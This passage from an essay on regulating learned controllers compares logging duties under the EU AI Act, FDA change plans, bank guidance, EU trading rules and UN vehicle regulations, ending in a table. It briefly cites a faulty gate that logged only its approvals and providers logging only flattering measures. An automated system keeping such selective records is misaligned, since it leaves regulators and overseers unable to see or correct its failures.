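None of these rules explicitly requires a multiplier or a margin to a limit. For multipliers, the closest provision is Annex IV of the AI Act, which requires the technical documentation to explain what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. A provider that trained with a multiplier could reasonably include it there. For margins, the closest provisions are the trading rules, which require firms to set limits and monitor their trading in real time.

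Some researchers want the law to be more specific. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, so the paper proposes a minimum record of these interactions. Cruise's car, for example, recorded the accident in detail, but the company still filed a report that left out the dragging.

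A fixed list also stops providers from logging only the measures that make their systems look good. Zhao and Scherer's faulty gate, for example, logged only its approvals. A provider might have defended that record under a rule that required only "appropriate" logs. A list that required logging every check would have exposed the problem.

The argument for leaving the choice to the provider is that systems differ and a list can become outdated. EU lawmakers recently moved in this direction for another document, the plan for monitoring a high-risk system after it goes on the market. Their amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. One stated reason is flexibility for providers.

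The argument against prescription is convincing for multipliers. Some deployed controllers have none, and an authority could not compare values from two providers, because a multiplier's value depends on its units and update rule.

Margins are more useful, but "margin" is too vague a term for a legal requirement. For a room at 24 degrees that is warming towards a limit of 26, one provider could correctly report a margin of 2 degrees and another a barrier value of 0. A rule could avoid this by requiring providers to report the data behind the margin, in this case the temperature, the limit in force and the time. Anyone could then calculate the distance to the limit in the same way.

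Those measurements mean the same thing whatever algorithm produced the policy, as do the software version, the proposed and executed actions, and any intervention by a safety filter. A regulator could therefore require them from a class of controllers without dictating how developers train the controllers. UN Regulation 157 already does this for software versions. Predicted margins, barrier values and multipliers are better left to the provider, who should explain what each one measures and how reliable it has been.

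The amount of storage needed is a serious objection to such a list only for fast robots with cameras. A rule for these robots would have to specify how often to save measurements and how long to keep them. Lawmakers would probably do better to write such details separately for each sector, as they did for insulin controllers and cars, than to put one list in the AI Act.

### The rules side by side

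| Rules | What must be logged | Who may see it | Changes that need new approval | What can be approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring, with fixed fields only for remote biometric identification | The provider and deployer, and authorities on request | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the purpose, often through the provider's own assessment | Changes that the first assessment describes |
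| FDA change plans | Each change and the analysis behind it, with separate rules for device logs | The maker, and the FDA during inspections | Significant changes outside the plan | The changes and tests in an authorised plan |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | No binding list | The bank, and examiners under their general powers | None by the regulator, but banks generally validate models before first use | No procedure |
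| EU trading rules, 2017/589 | Material changes, with the date and the people responsible, and orders for high-frequency traders | The firm, and regulators on request | Substantial updates, which a designated person in the firm authorises | No procedure |
| UN Regulation 156, vehicle software | Software versions before and after updates, with data for checking that they are intact | The carmaker and approval authorities | Updates that affect the approval of a vehicle system | The carmaker's update process, for up to three years |
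| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Activations, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and failures, with the time and software version | Depends on national law | Updates that affect the system's approval | Only the update process under Regulation 156 |
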